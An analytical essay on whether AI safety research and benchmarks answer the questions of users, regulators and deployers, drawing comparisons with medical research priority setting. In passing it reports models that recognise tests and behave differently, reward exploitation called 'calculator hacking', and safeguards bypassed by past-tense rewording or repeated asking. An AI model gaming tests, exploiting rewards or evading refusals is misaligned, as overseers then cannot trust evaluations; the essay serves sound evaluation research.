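The writers began with an earlier edition from 2025. They added proposals from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 29 governments, and from other recent work on priorities. They sent drafts to a steering committee and to everyone at the meeting, and revised the text over several rounds of comments. The result, published in July, was meant to capture broad agreement among researchers with different views.

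It groups research under assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. Resilience became a separate group in 2026 because incidents had been increasing. The writers gave particular weight to three problems:

- the misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent
- the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
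- AI that resists oversight, including models that recognise a test and change their behaviour.

Participants commented on the priorities but did not rank them. The list ranges from child safety and mental health to biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so most technical safety research would probably fit under at least one priority. Such research could match the list as easily as childhood cancer research matched the call for effective and kinder treatments.

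The Singapore text is more informative about problems that need something other than research. On child sexual abuse material, the participants judged the science comparatively mature and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common safeguards. They also thought existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Some people told the pressure ulcer PSP something similar. A count of papers on these problems could show a gap that more papers would not necessarily close.

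### What officials and state committees asked about

Officials at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have published a list of their own questions, including eleven about assessing the risks of AI and preparing for them (DSIT, 2024). They wanted to know, for example, how to tell whether AI or something else had caused a particular harm, whether companies have enough incentive to prevent harm, how to test the government's plans for a crisis, and which risks are the most urgent to reduce.

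This list is much closer to what a measure of mismatch requires, because the people who wrote it have to act on the answers. It overlaps little with the expert survey, since most of its eleven questions concern institutions, incentives or forecasting, and O'Brien and colleagues limited their survey to technical work on models and the systems around them. Someone could match funded AI projects to the officials' questions one by one, as Bish and colleagues did for childhood cancer. The list is unranked, though, and dates from February 2024. The department describes it as neither exhaustive nor definitive, and already had some evidence on every topic, so some of the questions may already have answers.

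Many US states have set up committees to study AI before deciding how to regulate it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks mentioned in 18 committee reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of over 700 risks drawn from 65 documents and sorted into 24 types. The table shows some of the largest differences and one type on which the two sets of documents were close.

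| Type of risk | Share of repository documents | Share of committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

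The article gives the committees' figure for cyberattacks and weapons as 13% in its text and 16% in its table. Only 16% corresponds to a whole number of reports, which is three.

Migineishvili and colleagues warn that the comparison is asymmetric. The repository's compilers chose documents that set out to classify the risks of AI, whereas the committees could discuss risks as much or as little as they liked. A committee might therefore mention a risk less often than those documents do without thinking it less serious.

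A rough correction is possible because the published percentages imply that the average repository document mentions about 8.5 of the 24 types and the average committee report about six. If the committees had mentioned every type proportionally less often, about six of the 18 reports would have included AI pursuing its own goals. None did, so the omission probably reflects a real difference in concerns. The asymmetry is even less likely to explain the committees' greater attention to unequal performance, because it should have lowered that figure.

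The difference in concerns does not by itself show a mismatch with research. The repository records which risks people discuss when they classify risks, which can differ greatly from the risks they study. Nearly half of its documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, but fewer than 1% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers were about scheming and deception. The committees were also not asked for research questions. Eleven of the 18 said they wanted to promote economic growth, and ten said they wanted to improve government services.

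It is also unclear who should change in response. Crowe and colleagues thought medical researchers should pay more attention to what patients and clinicians wanted. Migineishvili and colleagues mostly recommend the reverse, that researchers who study how people interact with computers should help policymakers notice risks they have overlooked. This could be reasonable if the committees left out risks because nobody raised them, rather than because they considered them and found them unimportant. Some risks may never have been raised in New Jersey, where the committee consulted 35 outside participants, 19 from industry and only three from civic groups.

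### What records of harm leave out

Records of past harm seem to avoid the problem of whose opinion to trust. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares 320 incidents involving AI companies with 359 papers on AI security and safety. It also checks whether 264 companies have policies that explain which faults outsiders may report, and sometimes what the company will pay for a report. Such a policy roughly indicates what a company wants to know about its own products.

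Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents. Just 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. More than half of the papers were about technical attacks, such as feeding a model misleading inputs, corrupting its training data or stealing a copy of the model. Misleading inputs and model theft together accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

The choice of papers explains part of this gap. All 359 came from four computer security conferences, where a study of discrimination would be out of place. Including AI ethics conferences, as Silva and Oduro did, would probably have narrowed the gap. The companies' silence is also hard to interpret, because 36% of them had no public way to report any fault, AI-related or not.

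Companies sometimes exclude a problem because they cannot fix it easily. OpenAI's policy rules out reports of harmful or false content on the grounds that these are not isolated faults that engineers can fix directly. Google gives similar reasons for handling such problems through a separate channel. The problems may still matter to users. As in the expert survey, judgements about what is practical have affected a list that readers could easily mistake for a list of needs.

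Research can also be ahead of its users, so whether it appears to match their questions can depend on when the two are compared. Academics published the first attack that copied a model through its ordinary interface in 2016. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to state that they accepted reports of such attacks, in 2023, though some companies may have accepted them earlier under general rules. A comparison of the papers with the policies in 2018 would have found researchers studying a problem no company had asked about.

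Incident records leave out harms that have not happened yet, however serious they might be. If a certain kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, there is a 75% chance (0.98^14) that none will happen in 14 years, which is about the period these incidents cover. The record would then look the same as if such disasters were impossible. Research that prevents a disaster also keeps it off the record, so a low count can be a sign that the research was worth doing.

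Past incidents are a particularly poor guide when the technology is changing quickly. The record of 320 incidents ends in December 2024. In 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks, which a security researcher relying on that record would have had little reason to expect.

Even harms that have occurred can be missing from the incident database because, as Piao and colleagues point out, it relies heavily on news stories and submissions from the public. Journalists notice a false story that millions of people have read, but a company can quietly repair a security flaw, and a careful thief may never be caught. Someone whose benefit claim a model wrongly marks as suspicious may not know that a model was involved, and so cannot report it.

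### Has anyone asked the users?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an exercise in which people affected by AI, or people making deployment decisions, ranked research questions about AI safety using a process like that of the James Lind Alliance (JLA). Several exercises have come close.

A JLA partnership on digital technology for mental health, which reported in 2018, comes nearest in method. It collected 1,369 questions from 644 people, including patients, carers and health workers. The organisers checked these against existing evidence and kept 134, which 628 participants helped to cut to 26 and then to a top ten. Healio (2018) quotes Chris Hollis and colleagues, who reported the results, as saying that researchers, developers and policymakers had largely set the agenda until then. The same could be said of AI safety, but the partnership covered digital technology in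 general, and only its use in mental health.

*Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* (Song, Ekezie and more than 50 co-authors, 2026) reports an exercise in which 51 experts, rather than patients, scored 155 research ideas about what AI could do for health. They used five criteria, including feasibility and fairness. The top priorities included using AI to predict disease outbreaks.

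Musbahi, Syed and colleagues (2021), in *Public patient views of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 28 members of the public, in four groups of seven, to choose their top five benefits and top five concerns about AI in healthcare. A concern alone doesn't show what research, if any, the person wants. Someone who worries about privacy may want a study of how often hospitals leak data, or may just want the hospital to stop sharing it.

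The CCC (2024), an American body that promotes computing research, describes a workshop that brought together academics and representatives of communities affected by automated decisions. One aim was to identify key research questions, but ranking them was not a stated goal. Without a ranking, nobody can tell which questions the communities would drop in favor of others.

### When users disagree about the threat

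Most people who use research on an illness agree that the illness exists, though they may want different things from the research. *Is Post-Burn Scarring a Research Priority?* mentions a review of JLA partnerships in which patients concentrated on symptoms and daily functioning, and clinicians on managing the disease. A patient can explain what it is like to live with the symptoms, and a clinician has little reason to doubt it. In AI safety, one participant may think that a model deceiving its developers is the greatest danger, while another thinks the idea is science fiction. The Lyme disease partnership faced a similar dispute over whether the chronic form of the disease exists.

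The JLA's usual scoring would handle such a dispute badly, because adding the two groups' points favours questions that both groups rank fairly high over a question that only one group ranks first. The final list could include only questions that everyone finds fairly interesting and omit the threat that half of the participants fear most.

Organisers could instead ask people to rank the questions about each threat separately. Everyone, including sceptics, would assume the threat was real and say what they would most need to know before acting. A hospital manager who doubts that an AI agent would ever deceive her staff can still say what evidence she would want if she thought it might. Funders would then have several short lists and would have to decide how much to spend on each threat, but that may be better than an overall ranking that hides the dispute.

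Some research could help settle the dispute. Before the workshop, participants could write down which finding would change their minds, and the organisers could turn the answers into questions. For example, people on both sides might want to know how often models behave well only because they recognise that they are being tested. Such a question could deserve a high rank even if no participant would have ranked it first.

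The participants would also need a say in the criteria. In *Cardiovascular imaging research priorities*, patients and the public helped choose the criteria for the final ranking, which were benefit to patients, less inequality in health care, and timely use in practice. The expert survey on AI used a threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion, set before anyone answered. Someone wrongly refused benefits or someone worried about human extinction might have chosen a different threshold.

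*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) suggests questions for anyone who involves the public in AI projects, including how the process will allow for disagreement and whether participants can influence decisions from earlier stages. The second question is especially relevant here because the organisers would have to list the threats before anyone could rank the questions under each threat. If participants could not change that list, the organisers would already have decided much of the outcome.

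Organisers would also need to change the evidence check, because a review recent enough for the JLA might cover only models that companies have since replaced. They would have to ask whether the review's answer still holds for current models.

Participants' lack of experience would be harder to make up for. A PSP depends on people who know an illness from living with it or treating it, but nobody has experience of the kinds of AI catastrophe that have never happened. Participants relying on their own experience would probably favour familiar harms, as incident records do. Organisers could brief them on unfamiliar ones, but whoever wrote the briefing would influence the ranking.

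Organisers would also have to decide whether to include AI companies. The JLA excludes drug companies because they have other ways to influence research. AI developers do too, but they also use research when they decide whether to release a model. Excluding them would leave out the people who make some of the most important deployment decisions, while including them would let them vote on which faults in their own products others should investigate. Organisers could let developers submit questions and publish their ranking separately from everyone else's.

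## Whether AI safety tests help the people who must decide

Nobody has yet asked people who make deployment decisions to rank research questions about AI safety, but researchers have asked some of them whether existing safety tests help. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items used to score a model on some aspect of safety, such as how often it refuses to help with a crime.

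Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records and learns that one model gave safe answers to 98% of the questions in a medical benchmark. The score doesn't show how often the model would leave a drug allergy out of the hospital's summaries, how much harm its mistakes would do, or how many of them staff or other software would catch. The score might make the model look more dangerous than it would be in the hospital if the benchmark's questions are unusually hard, or safer if the hospital's records are longer and messier than the test items.

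### What a score leaves out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. The table lists some of their counts next to the questions that someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system might ask.

| Question | What most benchmarks provide | Count among the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the model fail in this use? | The share of test items it failed | 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates |
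| How bad will the failures be? | No grading of harm | 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of these justify the levels |
| How will it behave in long conversations, with our safeguards? | Replies to single messages | 143 use isolated, single exchanges |
| What might go wrong that nobody has thought of? | Results for risks chosen in advance | 170 test only known risks, and two look for wholly unforeseen ones |

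Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative because the coding involved judgement. The counts also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every large developer uses.

To estimate how often a model will fail in use, they suggest taking one kind of harmful request and multiplying the share that the model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, with a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below is recalculated because two of the published results do not follow from the formula.

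| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxic language | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

In use, the model would fail about six times as often on sexual content as on violence, although violence looks like its worst problem on the benchmark alone. Neither ranking accounts for severity, and a developer might reasonably worry more about 11 bad replies on self-harm than about 9,000 sexual stories. The calculation also assumes that the model fails at the same rate on real requests as on the benchmark's, but real requests could be easier or harder to recognise as harmful.

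A company might also want to know what failures would cost. Yu and colleagues estimated how much a medium-sized service could expect to pay for copyright infringements by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They multiplied the model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%) by four numbers from outside the benchmark: the share of requests that try to provoke such failures (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), the number of requests a year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The result is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues offer only as a rough illustration. It covers only what the company would pay, which could be far less than what writers would lose.

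People making different decisions can need different figures from the same test. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of conversations in which American teenagers ask for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a good reply 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times greater, largely because far more teenagers use it. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would care about the total potential harm, while a school choosing between the two models would care more about the failure rates.

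Users also learn very little about rare failures from small tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the chance of failure, so models with similar scores can differ tenfold or more in how often they fail in use. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 requests and another once in 100,000. A test with 500 items would probably find no failures in either. At a million requests a day, though, the first would fail about 100 times and the second about ten.

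A perfect score on 500 test items only rules out failure rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, so a hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year could still have about 300 bad ones.

### Nineteen people who use benchmarks, or chose not to

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or related jobs (including a nurse and a venture capitalist) and three in policy. The interviews covered AI benchmarks in general, including their use for safety. Like the medical studies, and unlike the surveys of published papers, this study consulted people who use the results. But it asked them about existing tests and did not ask them to list the questions they wanted answered.

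People in all three groups found benchmarks useful for comparing models. In research, that comparison was often enough. One team leader said that an academic paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark, and a PhD student said he couldn't do his job without benchmarks.

People in product and policy also had to decide whether a better model was good enough. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. But a research scientist at a company said he got very nervous when colleagues argued that a benchmark showed a model was ready to launch.

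The most common complaint was that tests differed too much from how models were used. A PhD student who worked on medical AI found that scores on multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models performed in the clinic. A research scientist needed to know whether a model followed his company's own safety policy, which no public benchmark could measure. He also said his team rarely reported a single number, because improving one aspect of a model often made another worse.

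Other people didn't know how to interpret a score. An AI engineer gave the example of models that get 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark. That score could be excellent if people typically get 60%, but a law firm might still want to wait for a model that gets 95%. A senior engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

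Some interviewees had built their own tests. The AI engineer's team kept its test data secret so no developer could train a model on it. One company's chief technology officer had found no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, and the company checked its models' work by hand.

Bad scores influenced people more than good ones. A sharp drop could make a team look for a mistake, and a research engineer said that a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project. This makes sense, because a model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage a harder job, but one that passes might still fail at that job.

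Benchmarks also seem to have influenced more decisions than the complaints suggest. When Hardy and colleagues coded the interviews, they marked 10 passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a decision that a result had influenced, and only two as cases where a result had made no difference. But they marked only three passages as being about whether to use a model for a particular purpose, and many of the other decisions were probably about what to work on next.

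The researchers found participants through their own contacts, recommendations and social media, and few participants had deliberately avoided benchmarks. The three people in policy were two research scientists and a senior manager, so the study reveals little about what a regulator would need.

### Developers who don't know who uses their tests

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry and one in a university. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewees' work covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

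The developers thought that safety benchmarks should help people track progress, compare companies and hold them to account. But they often didn't know whether anyone used their own benchmarks for this, or at all. One had put his on a popular website for sharing models and data and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any company had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it, but without feedback he lost the incentive. Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it.

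The developers said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on product usage records, user feedback, and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model). This is more telling than the lack of feedback, because the developers know better than most people what a benchmark can do. One thought companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as public relations.

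Some of the problems would be hard to fix. Once a question is public, a company may train its next model on it, and one developer thought a test question stopped being valid once he had shared it with someone. Experts can also disagree about the right answer. Even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which replies were harmful, so the developer working on mental health held repeated training sessions and group discussions.

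Another developer thought a benchmark should record such disagreements, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. A company releasing a chatbot in 50 countries would presumably want to know where people are likely to find it offensive, which an average score would not show.

Li and colleagues write that the gap between the intended and actual uses of safety benchmarks is growing. Their interviews can't establish this, because they spoke to each person only once and had no earlier interviews for comparison. Some benchmarks that get no feedback may also have more users than their developers realise, because anyone can download a benchmark without telling its developer.

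### How access and search change the answers

Most benchmark scores come from sending questions to a model through an API, which lets one program use another. The public usually uses a chat website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in.

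The researchers took 198 questions from a benchmark on social bias and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety. They put each question to the model through the API and through the ChatGPT website, with and without web search, three times in each condition. This produced 4,812 answers within one week.

| Measure | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
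|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, bias questions | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Correct answers, SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Questions with inconsistent answers, bias | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| Questions with inconsistent answers, SafetyBench | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case, by as much as eight percentage points. On SafetyBench, the API did better than the website when search was off, but worse when it was on. On the bias questions, the differences between the API and the website were small enough to be due to chance.

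When search was on, the two versions also cited mostly different web pages, with only 4% of the pages cited for the same question appearing in the answers of both. Someone checking whether a chatbot sends people to reliable medical websites therefore could not test the API instead, even if both versions gave the same answers.

These results come from one model and one week. Questions about stereotypes may be a poor test of search, because search is more useful for recent facts. A business using the API would normally add its own instructions, which the researchers deliberately left out, so neither version shows exactly what the business's customers would see.

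The model refused to answer only six times, all on the bias questions, and it usually answered the same question on another attempt. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get round it by asking again. Six refusals of fairly harmless questions are not enough to show that asking again would work for dangerous ones, but the concern is reasonable. If a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. A 90% refusal rate could be reassuring to someone worried about a curious teenager who asks once, but not to someone worried about a determined criminal.

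The software around a model can matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models with questions on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task between several copies of it. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

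Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point, but the third lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold split each question into parts, often dropping the multiple-choice options, and then combined the replies. The effect varied widely between models, which the average does not show. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

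In a separate experiment, Gringras removed the options from multiple-choice questions and let models answer freely. This raised scores by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy, although the models had not become safer. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because another model judged the free answers. But a company that set a minimum score for release could pass or fail the same model depending on the format it chose.

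Some buyers want a single safety score for each model. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfectly reliable), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The score could therefore be useless or quite reliable, and Gringras concludes that it is too uncertain to use in deciding whether to release a model.

### Predicting behaviour after release

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. It gives three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, performance on a benchmark doesn't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't foresee everything people will do with a model. For example, researchers got past some models' safeguards by putting harmful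 requests in the past tense.

They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed, so someone who relied on the benchmarks would have missed the effect. In a medical study, models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. A hospital would also need to know how common such replies were.

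According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release has become harder because models now recognise more often that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A larger benchmark would not solve this, since a model could recognise 10,000 artificial questions as easily as 100.

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by making tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. After the release, the team repeated the check on real conversations to see whether the predictions were right. They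 analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

OpenAI's standard tests use difficult requests that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. The standard tests are also meant to show how a model handles rare and difficult cases. But OpenAI publishes their results when it releases a model, and a reader could easily take a better score to mean that there will be less misbehaviour.

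The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how a model's training rewards it. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to reduce.

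The simulation comes much closer than a benchmark to answering a developer's question about how often a model will fail, but it would help a hospital less. It excluded data from business customers and conversations with attached files, and summarizing a patient's records would probably involve both. Predictions from a public collection of conversations were weaker but still useful, so a hospital might be able to run a similar test on its own past records.

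*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to estimate the chance that a model's next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. It builds on the problem in ecology of estimating the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a species not yet caught. A classic method, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. Similarly, if testers examine 1,000 outputs and find four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next output is roughly 0.4%. This estimate could help a developer decide when to stop testing, but it doesn't measure how serious the new failure would be.

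### Early warnings and private tests

Benchmarks can still help narrow the choice of models. Running the same few hundred questions on ten models is cheap and quick, whereas testing ten models with doctors in several hospitals could take months. A hospital could use a benchmark to rule out the worst models and then test two or three of the others properly, even if the benchmark is too crude for the final choice.

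Tests for specific dangers can also change a release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies sometimes build such tests into their procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which senior leaders review an evaluation of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". The developer who told Hardy and colleagues that he had never seen a benchmark decide a launch may have worked only on products that nobody tested this way.

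The interviews in both studies suggest that companies' unpublished tests often suit the companies' decisions better than public benchmarks do, so developers may suffer little harm when the benchmarks fit their questions poorly. Hospitals and regulators, however, have to rely on the public results, which are hard to check.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Of the results it examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. A hospital that finds only one published score therefore has little idea how much another tester's score would differ.

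The interviews show that some people find benchmarks inadequate, but not how many. Even if Li and colleagues' five developers had been a random sample and none had used published benchmarks, the share of all developers who avoid them could have been as low as about half. The review of 210 benchmarks and the experiments on access and scaffolds don't have this weakness, but they didn't involve asking anyone what they needed to know. To find out how common the problem is, researchers could sample recent decisions to release or buy a model and ask the people responsible which test results they had seen, what else they had wanted to know, and whether any result would have changed their minds.

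## Why researchers choose other questions

A researcher can neglect a question that matters to users because she doesn't know they have it, because nobody will fund the work, or because another study would be easier to design or do more for her career. The remedy depends on the reason. A published list of priorities helps a researcher who doesn't know about the question, but not one who knows about it and can't get a grant.

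In medicine, investigators can look for the causes of researchers' choices of questions by comparing funders that select research in different ways. Most explanations of these choices in AI safety come from researchers describing their own field, and few people have tested them.

### Who picks the question

*Descriptive survey of non-commercial randomised controlled trials in the United Kingdom, 1980-2002* (Chalmers, Rounding and Lock, 2003) provides the best evidence that the questions studied depend on who chooses them. The survey, which helped to prompt the JLA, covers 1,464 randomised trials that had no commercial funder.

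| Main funder | How it mostly chose trials | Trials | What they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Research Council | From researchers' proposals | 323 | Mainly drugs, with cancer the most common illness |
| Medical research charities | From researchers' proposals | 371 | Mainly drugs, with cancer the most common illness |
| National Health Service (NHS) and health departments | By setting questions and inviting bids | 770 | More kinds of illness and treatment, including psychological therapy, education, social care and the way services are run |

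Chalmers and colleagues thought it likely that the NHS trials were more varied because the NHS commissioned work in neglected areas, while the other funders responded to researchers' interests. But the funders also had different purposes. The NHS runs hospitals, so it has reason to study how to organise care, whoever suggests the study, and a cancer charity will pay for cancer trials whether it commissions them or responds to researchers' proposals.

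Past funding and facilities also influenced which questions researchers chose. The Medical Research Council kept a separate budget for cancer trials until the late 1990s and supported an office in Cambridge to run them. Once such an office has statisticians and a network of hospitals, its next cancer trial is presumably much easier to start than a first trial on tinnitus. Researchers could end up concentrating on cancer even if they found tinnitus just as interesting.

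A fairer study would compare trials that researchers proposed with trials that the funder commissioned in the same programme, so that the budget and purpose were the same. This should be possible, since one NIHR programme invited both kinds of application in 2024.

The survey also suggests that drug trials can serve patients, not only drug companies. Companies had shown little interest in testing cheap medicines such as aspirin, comparing rival drugs or following patients for many years. The Medical Research Council paid for some large drug trials that measured outcomes patients care about and that companies had not studied before getting their drugs licensed. Researchers had proposed most of the council's trials, so researchers' and patients' interests sometimes coincided.

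Funders can also stop commissioning research for reasons unrelated to the questions. Of the 615 trials that the NHS research programme and the Department of Health funded between 1991 and 2002, 514 came from programmes that stopped commissioning between 1999 and 2002. Some of these programmes had a fixed term, and a reorganisation of the NHS abruptly ended the regional ones.

The regional programmes had been useful for trying out ideas on a small scale. One paid for a pilot study that compared surgery for burst brain aneurysms with a new method, in which doctors thread tiny coils into the aneurysm through a blood vessel. The results justified a large trial, funded by the Medical Research Council, which found a substantial advantage for the coils. Without a pilot, a researcher with a similar idea might have struggled to persuade the council to fund a large trial.

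### Breathing exercises for asthma

Crowe and colleagues suggest that trials test drugs more often than patients and clinicians ask about them because companies want to sell drugs, researchers rarely hear from the people who use their results, and drug trials are usually easier to design. They did not test any of these explanations, but they use a trial of breathing exercises for asthma to illustrate researchers' lack of contact with users.

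At the final meeting of the asthma priority setting partnership in March 2007, patients, clinicians and charity staff cut a list of 21 questions to ten, as Stewart describes in *Reflective report on the James Lind Alliance Asthma Priority Setting Meeting*. The Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions publicly funded trials, had committed to taking up the result. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, later said that without the partnership nobody would have discovered how much enthusiasm there was for research on breathing exercises. Crowe and colleagues report that a trial received funding as a result.

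This was presumably the BREATHE trial, which the same programme funded and Thomas (2017) reported in full. Holgate was one of its investigators. The meeting took place more than five years before the trial began recruiting in November 2012, and ten years before its results appeared.

The idea was not new to researchers, though. Thomas lists earlier trials of yogic breathing, of the Buteyko method (another system of breathing exercises) and of exercises taught by physiotherapists. A 2004 systematic review had called for larger trials, and members of the BREATHE team had run two trials with positive results.

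Patients' interest was also already known. Stewart notes that the final ten questions were close to a list the charity Asthma UK had made before the meeting, and Thomas writes that the charity had also identified breathing exercises as a priority. The partnership may therefore have helped more by showing a funder that patients and some clinicians wanted the same thing than by giving researchers an idea. Even this is uncertain, because the programme might have funded the trial anyway.

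The BREATHE trial did address a question useful to patients. Earlier studies had found that exercises taught by a physiotherapist could help, but most people with asthma couldn't get an appointment with a suitable one. The trial tested whether a DVD and booklet would work as well, and what they would cost. The researchers randomly assigned 655 people from 34 general practices to the DVD and booklet, three sessions with a physiotherapist, or usual care.

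In *Physiotherapy breathing retraining for asthma*, Bruton, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that teaching by DVD and teaching by a physiotherapist had both improved patients' quality of life after a year. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, the DVD group scored 0.28 points better than the usual-care group (95% interval 0.11 to 0.44), and the physiotherapy group scored 0.24 points better (0.04 to 0.44). These average differences are modest, below the 0.5-point change that Thomas counted as large enough to matter to a patient. In the DVD group, 62% of patients improved by at least that much, compared with 56% of the usual-care group. But the DVD was as good as the physiotherapist, and asthma care cost less overall in both groups than in the usual-care group.

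### Why a drug trial is easier

BREATHE also illustrates what Crowe and colleagues call "methodological disincentives". In a drug trial, researchers can give the comparison group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but people who do breathing exercises know that they are doing them. Although the nurses who carried out the final assessments did not know each patient's group, the main result was the patients' own rating of their quality of life, and knowing their treatment could have influenced that rating.

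Quality of life improved in BREATHE, but lung function did not change significantly. The researchers think the exercises helped people cope with an illness that was no better. Patients may instead have reported feeling better because they had received something new and expected it to help.

An earlier trial, published in 2009, dealt with part of this problem by giving the comparison group the same amount of time with a nurse, who taught them about asthma. After six months, those who had learned the exercises still reported a much better quality of life. Careful researchers can therefore replace the dummy pill, but they have to invent a substitute for each treatment and persuade reviewers that it is good enough.

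The BREATHE researchers also had to create the treatment before testing it. They developed the DVD and booklet with doctors, physiotherapists, psychologists and patients, and tried them on 29 people with asthma. One physiotherapist gave all the personal sessions, which kept them consistent but makes it hard to know whether other physiotherapists would do as well. *Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma* notes that a 2020 review, which included BREATHE, still rated the certainty of the evidence from moderate to very low, depending on the outcome.

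A researcher who wants a clear answer and a quick publication might reasonably prefer to test a pill, because psychological therapies and services are harder to test. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the NHS commissioned many trials of therapies and services, and some researchers in the same country and the same years were willing to run them.

### Selection for visible progress

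AI safety researchers also worry that easy work displaces more important work. They often call this the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

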